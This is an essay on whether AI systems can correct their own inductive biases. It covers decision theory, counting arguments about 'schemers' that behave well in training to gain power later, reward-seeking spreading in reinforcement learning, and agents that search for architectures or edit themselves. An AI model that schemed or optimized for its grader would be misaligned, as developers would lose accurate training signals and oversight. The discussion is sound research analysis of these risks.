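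Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent takes them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by what they would bring about. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) expresses the difference through the probabilities that each theory uses. If o is an outcome, U(o) is its value and a is an action, the two scores are

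EDT: Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

CDT: Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a. This cuts the action's links to its causes but not to its effects.

For the evidential agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

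The causal agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so the causal agent does that and usually finds the opaque box empty. With these amounts, the evidential agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the two theories can disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance.

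Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades without settling it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. People who take one box point out that they end up richer, and people who take both reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational behaviour. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that many decision theorists have expressed strong opinions about which theory is best for this problem without specifying an objective measure of performance for ranking the theories.

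The smoking lesion problem is a variant that is awkward for evidential decision theory (EDT). In it, an inherited condition causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, and smoking itself does no harm. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) concludes that the evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking is a sign of the condition, while the causal agent smokes. Defenders of EDT often answer that an agent who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more about the condition from smoking. Neither theory is so clearly better that the other can be treated as a simple factual mistake.

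### Can training data choose between the theories?

Most decisions provide no evidence for favouring evidential decision theory (EDT) over causal decision theory (CDT), or the reverse. When someone takes an umbrella, doing so gives them no new information about the weather, so P(o | a) equals P(o | do(a)) and both theories rank the options the same way. Both also favour switching doors in the Monty Hall problem. A learner therefore can't infer which theory produced such choices, however many it sees.

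Causal and evidential decision theory may disagree more often for AI systems than for people. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal agent defects because it treats its copy's move as given. An evidential agent takes its own move as almost certain evidence of what its copy will do, so it cooperates. Developers often run many copies of one model at once, so a version of this choice can come up in ordinary use.

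Even if training includes Newcomb's problem, the optimizer doesn't impose a fixed decision theory. For example, suppose a simple learner takes one box with probability p, and training makes whichever action earns more on average more likely. Whether it learns to take one box or two depends on what the predictor knows.

| What the predictor knows | Average from one box | Average from both | What the learner ends up doing |
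|---|---|---|---|
| The actual choice, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 | Takes one box |
| Only p, so it fills the box with probability p (here p = 0.5) | $500,000 | $501,000 | Takes both |

With the second predictor, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more at every value of p, so p falls steadily. As p falls, the million becomes rarer, and the learner ends up with about $1,000 a round. Always taking one box would have earned it $1,000,000 a round. The learning rule doesn't account for this because it compares actions under the current policy and leaves out the policy's effect on the predictor. The same rule therefore produces evidential behaviour in one setting and causal behaviour in the other. Neither result shows how the learner would reason, if it reasons at all, about a new kind of predictor.

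Unlike the simple learner, language models also learn about these puzzles from what people have written about them. Philosophers' papers, blog posts and forum threads contain arguments for both answers, often at length. This text directly addresses the cases where EDT and CDT differ, so it could determine what a model does in them. But to predict the text, a model only needs to identify what kind of author is writing and continue the argument accordingly, without holding a decision theory itself. Fine-tuning then gives the model a more consistent character, which may favor one answer without the developers having thought about it.

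Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on such questions in 2024. Some questions had an answer that every decision theorist would accept, such as what a causal agent would do in a particular case, and these measured how well a model understood the subject. Others asked about cases on which decision theorists disagree, and these measured the model's attitude. Attitudes varied significantly between models but were consistent across types of question. Models that understood the subject better leaned more towards evidential decision theory.

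The variation between models is the most useful evidence here about the learner's bias. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, nearly all leading language models at the time were transformers, usually trained with Adam or a related optimizer. If that shared bias determined a decision theory, the models should have agreed. The trend with capability might exist because better reasoning favours EDT, or because the more capable models learned from different text or were fine-tuned differently. All these models are now at least two years old, and current ones may answer differently.

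The bias towards simple Boolean functions does not yet predict which decision theory a trained network will use. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the simplicity of short strings of yes-or-no answers, whereas a decision theory is a general method for choosing. It also isn't clear whether EDT or CDT is simpler. EDT is simpler for a program that stores how often things occur together, because the program can calculate P(o | a) directly but needs a causal diagram as well to calculate P(o | do(a)). CDT may be simpler for a program that already represents the world as causes and effects, because the program can trace the effects of an action and ignore everything that the action is merely evidence for. Nobody has measured which theory has the shorter description for a trained language model.

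### Would a causal agent correct itself?

If training could produce either theory, it matters whether an AI would later repair a bad one. Participants in an online forum discussed this when one asked why the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky co-founded, had once treated decision theory as a problem to solve before anyone built a self-improving AI. An AI that noticed its decision theory made it exploitable could presumably replace the theory, as it would any other faulty part.

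An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would replace it, but not with evidential decision theory. Suppose the agent learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem many times, and that it can rewrite itself now. Some predictors will base their predictions on a scan of the agent made on Tuesday. Rewriting itself to take one box in those cases will cause them to fill the box, so the agent does it. Other predictors scanned the agent on Sunday. Nothing it does on Monday can change their predictions, so it writes a successor that takes both boxes whenever the scan came before the rewrite. Yudkowsky calls this successor "Son-of-CDT". An evidential agent would treat a commitment to take one box as evidence that Sunday's predictors had filled the box too, so it would write a successor that takes one box in both cases.

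Yudkowsky argued in a 2018 discussion that this leaves the causal agent's descendants open to exploitation, and that reflection doesn't remove the weakness. Suppose a causal agent must offer to split $10 with a second agent, and neither gets anything if the second agent refuses. The second agent follows logical decision theory, which Yudkowsky prefers. Roughly, it chooses as if it controlled the result of its own reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in another agent's prediction of it. It can therefore adopt a policy of refusing anything below $9.99. The causal agent predicts this and offers $9.99, since one cent is better than nothing. Building a tougher successor doesn't seem to help, because the causal agent expects the second agent to refuse low offers from the successor too, and sees no way for its choice of successor to influence that policy.

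Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, thought with more than 99% probability that an aligned superintelligence would be safe with CDT, and raised several objections:

- If no rival AI exists yet, the causal agent can foresee all this and turn itself into something unexploitable before a rival appears.
- "Son-of-CDT" could be almost anything, since what the causal agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects. If future agents of Yudkowsky's kind will treat some sort of newly built agent fairly, the causal agent will build that sort.
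- If those agents instead punish everything that anyone built after a causal agent existed, the punishment falls on every AI, because at least one human being has already reasoned causally.
- The first unbounded superintelligence could make sure that no rival capable of exploiting it ever comes into being.

Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a specific algorithm that causal agents would converge on, and that it is as well defined as CDT. Cohen was not persuaded. Linda Linsefors, another participant, added that the exploiting agent must know where its victim came from, so a successor that could hide its history or make it uncertain might escape. Yudkowsky also accepted that a causal agent could be acceptable for a limited task if it could not freely modify itself and thought only about things nearby in space and time.

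Much of this disagreement depends on when the rival forms its policy and what that policy responds to. The causal agent has a reason to choose its successor well only if that choice can influence the rival, as it can with Tuesday's scan but not Sunday's. Cohen's first objection is strong for a rival that doesn't exist yet and will study its opponents, but weaker for one that is already running or too far away to be affected. Another commenter observed that a causal agent would not rewrite itself to cooperate with copies so distant that no signal could ever pass between them.

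The wider dispute was whether decision theory is more like values or more like empirical belief. One participant thought it is probably more like values, because sufficiently intelligent beings have no reason to end up with the same theory, and because causal and evidential agents would modify themselves into different things. This participant thought the choice of a universal prior was the other main thing that might be subjective in this way. A second participant found this view of decision theory extremely unlikely, since greater intelligence should reliably lead an agent to cooperate with its copies. This participant pointed out that Bayesian priors also converge only within classes. Decision theories may form similar classes, and in practice nearly all real minds might fall into a single one.

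Both participants accepted that an agent's starting point can affect where it ends up, but they disagreed about how many starting points lead to the same place. Sunday's scan supports the first participant in one narrow respect, since two agents with the same information and perfect reasoning build different successors. It is unclear how much that difference would matter for a real AI. If the first participant is right, decision theory is a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, as Yudkowsky suggested, and the data and the learner's bias would together have determined the system's decision theory.

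Wei Dai was less worried that an AI would settle on causal decision theory (CDT) than that it would make subtler mistakes. For example, an agent that spends too long simulating an opponent gives the opponent an incentive to commit first to accepting only a favourable deal. Dai would prefer an AI that works out decision theory by doing philosophy well, though doing it badly would be a serious risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that programmers who can't solve a philosophical problem themselves are unlikely to know that a computation will output the right answer.

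### Counting the goals that fit

Training data can leave a system's goals open in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent trained with rewards to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals fitted every training level, so something other than the data determined which one the agent learned.

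In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether similar gaps could produce "schemers", AIs that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He considered two arguments that they could. According to the first, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour during training serves nearly all of them, while a system that wants what its developers intended needs a fairly specific goal. Far more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so if training picks among the goals that earn a high reward, it may well pick a schemer's. The second argument is that some of these many goals are likely to be simpler than the intended one, and training may favour simple goals.

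Carlsmith treated the counting argument cautiously, mainly as a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously. He estimated the overall chance of scheming at about 25% if developers trained capable, goal-directed AIs with ordinary methods. He gave less weight to the simplicity argument, because the benefit of a simpler goal is probably small and a schemer must also reason about when to behave.

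Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that counting arguments provide no evidence for scheming. They argued that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, as with the 2²⁸ rules that agree with 100 of the 128 answers. Yet trained networks usually do well on new data. They also rejected the idea that a network has a slot for a goal, which training fills from a long list.

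Critics objected that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued for counting programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Far more settings of the weights compute a simple function than a complex one, so counting them correctly predicts that networks generalize. The success of neural networks therefore refutes arguments that count functions, but not every counting argument.

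Hubinger's reply is consistent with the measurements of P(f), which in effect count weights. But it makes the argument about schemers much harder to complete, because someone would have to estimate how much of weight space each kind of goal fills. The result depends heavily on numbers nobody has, as a rough calculation shows. If the probability of a goal halves with each extra bit in its description, and the intended goal takes 20 bits while the alternatives take 30, each alternative is about 1,000 times less likely than the intended goal, but there are about a billion 30-bit descriptions.

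| Share of 30-bit descriptions that lead to scheming | Number of such goals | Odds of a schemer over the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | About a million | 1,000 to 1 |
| One in a million | About a thousand | 1 to 1 |
| One in a billion | About one | 1 to 1,000 |

Each row uses the same bias towards simplicity. Changing the share of goals that lead to scheming changes the conclusion completely. So would changing how fast probability falls with complexity, which Mingard and colleagues did in small networks by varying the initial weights. The lengths of 20 and 30 bits are invented too. A language model trained on billions of pages about helpfulness may need very little extra to represent being helpful, but the same architecture would have no short way to describe it before training. How simple a goal is therefore depends on what the network has already learned, and pretraining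 may affect this more than the architecture does.

### What varied reinforcement learning favours

Since 2025, researchers have moved from counting possible goals to modelling how traits spread during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that such training obeys an equation that George Price devised to describe natural selection. For any trait that an observer can score from a prompt and an answer, the change in its average level T over one training step is

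ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is an answer's score on the trait, ω is the factor by which the step changes the answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. The reward enters the equation only through its effect on ω.

For example, suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and 60% of the flattering answers and 45% of the others are correct, which makes 48% correct overall. If a training step keeps only the correct answers and scales up their probabilities, the flattering share rises to 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.48, or 25%, although nobody rewarded flattery. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

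The pattern also held in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where exact calculation was possible. A trait rose when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and fell when the correlation was negative. If no answer had the trait at the start, it couldn't rise.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Doing the arithmetic would have earned more reward because it always gives the right answer, but following suggestions was easy for a small model to learn and was rewarded often enough to become a habit.

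Some traits that might spread this way are more worrying than flattery. A "reward-seeker", for example, reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that, whatever the task. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when this habit replaces ordinary skill. In the model, reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more reward than the alternative. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one training environment can carry over to others.

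Suppose 1% of a model's attempts involve reward-seeking. They succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, so each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.2. After ten rounds, ordinary skill has improved enough to remove this advantage, and reward-seeking has reached only about 6%. If the model instead trains in five environments at once, and half of each increase in reward-seeking carries over to each of the other four, the log-odds of reward-seeking grow three times as fast, and it reaches about 71% after ten rounds. If ordinary skill carried over equally well, it would catch up in a third of the time, and reward-seeking would again stop at about 6%.

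The toy model therefore predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking when reward-seeking has an initial advantage and carries over to new tasks at least as well as competing skills. Even a very rare habit can win if training is varied enough. Each time the habit's starting probability falls by a given factor, the number of environments needed rises by a roughly constant factor.

*Physics of RL* describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the sharp division of attempts into two types and the assumption that ordinary skill doesn't help a reward-seeker. One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and isn't reward-seeking, so an advantage for general strategies isn't necessarily an advantage for reward-seeking. Another asked whether the model separates good outcomes from bad ones. It doesn't, since a reward-seeker might behave well, for instance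 by asking itself what a good grader would want.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces this sketch with a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It too predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even when total computation stays the same. The team checked the framework's measurements in several reinforcement learning set-ups.

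Tests on larger models have given mixed results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two experiments used different models and training runs, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

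The versions of o3 came from one training run, so a difference in architecture can't explain why the later ones cared more about the grader. More training changed what the model valued, and the starting model can affect this too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Those habits come mostly from pretraining and fine-tuning, so retraining the same architecture on different text could produce a model with different values.

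## Can reflection reach the architecture and the training algorithm?

The best reason to think that reflection can reach the biases that retraining leaves in place is that architectures and optimizers are code, which AI systems can now write, run and edit. A system that suspected that its architecture had a bad bias could propose a different one, train a network with it and compare the results, and parts of this process already work.

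### Learning part of an architecture from data

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney and colleagues replaced two of the transformer's non-linear functions with learned curves. The first function is GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU used in the small network that processes each token between attention layers. The second is softmax, which the attention layers use to turn scores for how well tokens match into shares that add up to one. Each learned curve consists of evenly spaced points joined by straight lines, and training can change the height of every point.

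The method has four steps:

1. Draw random weights for several copies of the network (eight for most of the experiments on algorithms), which all share the same curves.
2. Set aside part of the training data, for example 20%. Train each copy's weights on the rest, and adjust the shared curves to lower the copies' total error on the part set aside.
3. Freeze the curves and discard the weights.
4. Draw new weights and train the network in the ordinary way, on the same task or a different one.

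If wₘ stands for the weights of copy m and c for the heights of the points, the updates in step 2 are, in simplified form,

wₘ ← wₘ − η∇L(wₘ, c; training part)

c ← c − η∇Σₘ L(wₘ, c; held-out part)

The held-out data and the extra copies stop the curves from adapting to one set of weights. By step 4 the curves are a fixed part of a new architecture, and any benefit they bring comes from that architecture's inductive bias.

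The team tried eight small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance and copying a list. On addition and nested arithmetic, the new architectures learned two to three times as fast as a carefully tuned standard transformer. On some tasks the standard transformer fitted its training data perfectly but made mistakes on new examples, and the new architecture eliminated those mistakes. Results also varied less between random seeds.

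On the copying task, the team trained the weights on lists of 2 to 10 items but tuned the curves on lists of up to 15. The retrained network then did better on lists of 16 to 20, though it still made errors. The tuning had built some ability to handle longer lists into the architecture.

These gains rarely carried over to other tasks. An architecture tuned for addition also helped with adding reversed numbers, but many tuned architectures did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for.

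Language gave the opposite result. On a collection of simple children's stories, tuned curves usually changed next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point, although two of the widest models gained more than two. In a larger test, the team tuned a curve in a two-layer model and reused it in deeper ones. At 12 layers and 162 million weights, the model with the tuned curve had a loss of 3.68 on web text, compared with 3.72 for both ReLU and GeLU. Curves tuned on one language dataset worked about as well on others, including computer code. The standard transformer already seems to suit language, which isn't surprising, since people have spent years choosing parts that work well on it.

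This is a small case of data correcting an architecture. Benthall argued that an agent can't improve its prior, because the prior is whatever the agent did not learn from data. The curves have now been learned from data, so they are no longer part of the prior in that sense. The prior now consists of the rest of the transformer and the method that tuned the curves.

### AI systems that design learning algorithms

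Researchers have used similar methods to learn the training rule itself. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning rule that Google DeepMind discovered by machine. People usually write the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights, but here a second neural network supplied it. That network started with random weights, so the rule was random at first. Many agents used the rule to learn different games, and the researchers adjusted the second network to improve the agents' performance.

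A version discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in unfamiliar sets of games with very different images and controls. The method matched or beat leading hand-designed rules on several benchmarks and improved as the researchers added more varied games.

Language models can also propose changes in code. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) reports that an AI agent modified the optimizer for a language model with 124 million weights, and that the modified version outperformed both Muon and AdamW throughout training. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports that an agent switched a live recommendation system to a different known optimizer, which improved the results for real users.

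Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave the search to a team of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Linear attention is an alternative to ordinary attention that needs less computation and summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Each agent's instructions gave it a different scientific background. These agents proposed designs, other agents reviewed and programmed them, and the system trained the resulting models with 150 million weights. It tested 63 designs in 80 rounds.

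The best design adds a second, simpler memory, which holds information useful for any query, and updates it before the main one. Four agents developed it through a chain of revisions. One tried updating the main memory first, which improved language prediction but made retrieval worse. Another used that failure to work out the order that succeeded. At 1.3 billion weights, the design beat the agents' starting architecture in every category the team tested.

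Choosing good experiments may be the hardest part of such work to automate. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, including choosing pretraining data and training language models. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the scores reflect the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing time to reach the same results. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

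Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the research literature in any of the AI or human submissions they examined. Most of the human submissions and most of those from the more efficient AI runs combined known methods, while the less efficient runs mostly tuned existing recipes. The tuned curves show that finding a better architecture doesn't always require a new idea.

### Where the search gets its own biases

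A search for a better architecture needs a set of candidates, a score for comparing them and a method for deciding what to try next. Each can favour some architectures over others before the search produces any results.

Teney and colleagues found that whether gradient descent reaches good curves depends heavily on how the candidates are described. Polynomials with terms up to x¹⁸ can reproduce the finished language curves almost exactly, and networks that use them perform about as well. But when the team adjusted the polynomials' coefficients directly from the start, instead of learning curves made of straight lines, the search failed completely, even though good functions were available. Similarly, when training adjusts a network's weights, the parameter-function map affects which functions it finds.

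Widening the set of candidates makes the search harder. *OPTScientist* (2026), which presents a multi-agent search for optimizers, notes that searching within one family is reliable but finds only variants of known methods, while most of the wider space is useless. It therefore writes optimizers in a restricted programming language, so that a compiler can reject many broken ones before training. Liu and colleagues let their agents redesign the memory but kept the network's depth, its width and the optimizer fixed. They also rejected any design that made a training step more than 20% slower.

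The score can change which architecture wins. Liu and colleagues ran a second search that scored architectures only on language prediction. The table compares the winners of both searches with the starting architecture, all at 150 million weights. Lower perplexity is better. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Architecture | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText perplexity | Common-sense questions, % | Retrieval from context, % |
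|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 54.74 | 34.93 | 43.60 | 25.79 |
| Winner on language prediction alone | 46.40 | 34.59 | 42.25 | 26.73 |
| Winner on all three kinds of test | 52.33 | 33.84 | 43.29 | 29.76 |

The search on language prediction alone greatly improved the LAMBADA score, but its winner did worse than the starting point on common-sense questions. Each row comes from a single search, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

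Even the broader score overstated the improvement. To save time, the agents used a quick test of retrieval, on which the winning design raised the score from 29% to 50%. On the full test, the score rose only from 26% to 30%. For common-sense questions, the quick test showed a slight gain, but the full test showed a slight loss.

Time limits have a similar effect. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a popular setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits a training program, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the validation score improves. The agent would discard a change that slows early progress but helps after a week of training.

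A language model's habits can affect the order of the search. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), a conventional search program suggested batches of 61 examples and a total batch of 133,143 tokens. The language model changed these to 64 and 131,072, both powers of two. This was sensible because the hardware handles such sizes efficiently, but the model would have been equally likely to round them if other sizes had been better for learning.

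Habits can also make a search stop improving. When Liu and colleagues removed the scientific backgrounds from their agents, the best design came in round 22 and scored about half as well as the full team's best, which came in round 68.

Engineers could use another search to improve the candidates, score or method, but that search would need its own candidates, score and method. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this regress in *Hyperagents*. When one program improves another, the first program's design limits the improvements it can make, and adding a third program to improve the first only moves the limit up a level. They therefore combine the program that does the task and the program that makes the changes in one body of code, all of which the system may edit.

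The resulting agents learned better ways to improve themselves, such as keeping records of past attempts. What they learned from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped them improve at grading mathematics. But the language model inside them stayed frozen, and people fixed the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on. An improver that can edit itself doesn't need a separate program to improve it, but it still needs a standard of success.

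### A tie that no score can break

The regress matters because better architectures don't always score better in the end. An example shows how two architectures can tie on everything anyone can measure and still disagree about half of all cases.

The inputs are four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Both architectures have two weights, which can also be 0 or 1, and both answer yes if their result is odd:

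Left architecture: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Right architecture: w₁x₃ + w₂x₄

Suppose every case with a known answer contains an even number of ones. There are eight such cases, and the right answer is yes when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. When the answer is yes, exactly one of x₃ and x₄ is also 1, because otherwise the total would be odd. Both architectures can therefore fit all the data, but each does so only when both of its weights equal 1.

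| x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | Known answer | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 1 0 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 0 0 0 | None | Yes | No |
| 1 1 0 1 | None | No | Yes |

The two trained networks agree on all eight cases with an even number of ones and disagree on all eight with an odd number. Holding out data doesn't help choose between them, since each architecture can learn the rule from any seven of the known cases and get the eighth right. Comparing their size or learning speed doesn't help either, because swapping the first pair of inputs with the second turns one architecture into the other and leaves the set of known cases and answers unchanged. The two are therefore the same size and, on average, learn equally fast.

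A search could still pick one, such as the first it tried, but that choice would not depend on which is right. A single labelled case with an odd number of ones would show which it is.

The example extends a three-input example from *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, in which Lu (2026) studies when an agent can safely stop consulting a teacher. In Lu's example, the agent asks three different questions and gets correct answers, but two rules still fit. The third answer followed from the first two, so it added no information. An agent can be certain of the rule only if it knows which rules are possible and its questions are enough to tell them apart.

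Lu also proves that no program can work out a sufficient set of questions for every possible pair of rules from their code alone. Trying inputs one after another will eventually reveal a disagreement if two programs differ, but the search may go on forever if they always give the same answers. A system could therefore discover that the left and right architectures disagree without any new labels, but the disagreement wouldn't show which to trust.

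Ties on a single score happen in practice. At 1.3 billion weights, two of the architectures that Liu and colleagues used for comparison had the same perplexity on WikiText, 16.05. On retrieval from context, one got 59% of the answers right and the other 67%. The retrieval test separates these two architectures, which a search using only WikiText perplexity could not have done.

### Using induction to assess induction

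A search by score has one advantage over the ideal Bayesian agents that could not repair their priors. The two urn agents refused to swap priors because each used its own prior to predict which would do better. Suppose they instead forecast the next ball from 100 urns, each of which started with ten balls of each colour and has so far given three reds and six whites. The agent that believes in a fixed chance of red would incur a total penalty of about 31, and the agent that believes in the ten-and-ten urn about 23. A procedure that adopts whichever prior scored better would almost always choose the ten-and-ten prior.

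An agent that kept using the losing prior would attribute the result to bad luck. The search by score judges a prior by its measured performance rather than by the prior's own prediction of that performance. *Darwin Gödel Machine (2025)* takes the same approach to self-modifying programs. An earlier theoretical design, the Gödel Machine, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, which is rarely possible. The newer system tests each change in experiments instead.

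But relying on test results is induction, because it assumes that what worked on past tests will work on future questions. An architecture search meant to improve how a system learns from experience already relies on experience.

Yudkowsky defends this kind of loop. In *My Kind of Reflection*, he says he had in mind an AI deciding whether to rewrite the part of its code that performs induction. The AI has to use its current mind to predict what the rewrite would do, and if induction works, deciding without it would mean using less than the AI knows. The AI can therefore legitimately check induction's record to judge whether it works, but answering "Why does induction work?" with "Because induction works" would be circular.

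Yudkowsky thinks such inspection should lead to improvements. People once found Thor a simpler explanation for lightning than Maxwell's equations, because a god with human motives is easy to imagine. They now judge the equations simpler, in the sense that they take less information to specify. People corrected their idea of simplicity using the same minds that had held the old idea.

The defence shows that a reasoner may use induction to judge induction, but not that every reasoner who does so will reach correct conclusions. A mind that expects things to succeed because they failed before would also approve of its own reasoning. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection would have removed brains with such a prior, so people have some reason to trust their own. Engineers have likewise discarded architectures that learned badly. In both cases, selection acts only on errors that had consequences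 at the time.

*My Kind of Reflection* also warns against treating consistency as evidence. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will an invented map and four copies of it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not yet worked out a formal difference between a good reflective loop and circular logic.

### Does the starting point wash out?

A theorem about universal priors, which cover every computer program and favour short ones, suggests that the regress might be harmless. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. For two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that for every x,

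K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program in language U that outputs x, and c is the length of an interpreter for V written in U. Christiano's example of a terrible programming language includes such an interpreter.

Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so the priors satisfy

P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · P_V(x)

and a learner that starts with the worse language loses at most c bits in total, however much data arrives. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* identifies an inequality of this form as the central step in proving that a universal prior's predictions converge to the truth.

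The constant c can be large. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 wrong predictions for each bit of the shortest program that generates the data. If that program takes 1,000 bits in a good language, the learner makes at most about 1,400 errors. If a bad language adds an interpreter of 10,000 bits, the limit rises to about 15,400. That many errors hardly matter over a billion predictions that the learner can check, but the limit allows every one of the first few thousand predictions to be wrong, and those may be the ones that matter. A sufficiently perverse language can make c arbitrarily large.

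Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that real learners can't rely on even this guarantee. Two well-known objections to universal priors are that the choice of language is arbitrary and that no computer can calculate the prior exactly. Defenders reply that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, and that computers can calculate approximations. Neth shows that these replies conflict, because the approximations do not always converge.

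The reason is an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, a computer can also produce a sequence that starts with 0 and always continues with the digit the prior makes less likely. The prior never gives the next digit a probability above one half, so it gives the first n digits a probability of at most 2^(1−n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Every computable prior rules out some computable pattern in this way, and different priors can rule out different patterns, so two learners may see the same data forever and never agree.

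Two forecasters predict a sequence of zeros and ones. The first believes that a coin of unknown bias produces it, with every bias equally likely. The second gives that hypothesis a probability of one half and gives the other half to the hypothesis that the digits alternate (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on). If the digits do alternate, the first forecaster will go on giving each digit a probability of about one half, while the second will be more than 99.9% sure of the alternation after ten digits.

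The coin forecaster can't correct itself by learning, because its prior gives the alternating sequence a probability of zero. But its fault shows up when each forecaster is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. After ten digits, the coin forecaster has lost about 11.4 bits and its rival about one, so anyone who compared the two would switch to the rival. The coin forecaster loses roughly another bit with every further digit.

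Neth's argument therefore removes the guarantee that a learner will overcome a bad start by itself, and it applies to neural networks because they are computable. The argument leaves open whether a bad start will last, which depends on whether the disagreement is about something that can be checked against later observations.

### Which faults can a learner find?

A learner can find and change one of its own biases if the bias causes errors that lower a score the learner can measure, and if the learner can reach an alternative that scores better. It doesn't need to have started with the right bias. A transformer's difficulty with copying long lists is an example, since Teney and colleagues needed only a test with longer lists and a set of curves that included better ones.

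The alternative is necessary because a poor score isn't always recognizable as poor. The coin forecaster can't distinguish an alternating sequence from fair coin flips, so there seems to be nothing left to explain. Its losses indicate a fault only when another forecaster does better.

A fault can also be too rare to notice, like the occasional catastrophic answer in Kokotajlo's objection to Christiano's method. Differences between random seeds can hide even a much more common fault. A targeted test could find such faults, but only if somebody already suspects them.

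Biases are more likely to persist when their faults appear in no score at all. There are at least two ways this can happen:

- The answer exists but nobody has it yet, as with the cases that have an odd number of ones. Predictions about the distant future and judgements about situations that have never occurred belong here. Such faults become measurable if the answers arrive, though perhaps too late to be useful.
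- People don't agree on what would count as the right answer. The choice between causal and evidential decision theory may be a fault of this sort, since each theory implies its own way of scoring decisions.

Optimizing the measured score still changes these biases, because each new architecture fills the gaps in its own way. A search may therefore change an unmeasured bias many times without improving it, and can even make it worse. In the search on language prediction alone, common-sense accuracy fell, and the researchers know this only because they measured it afterwards.

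### When the model does the revising

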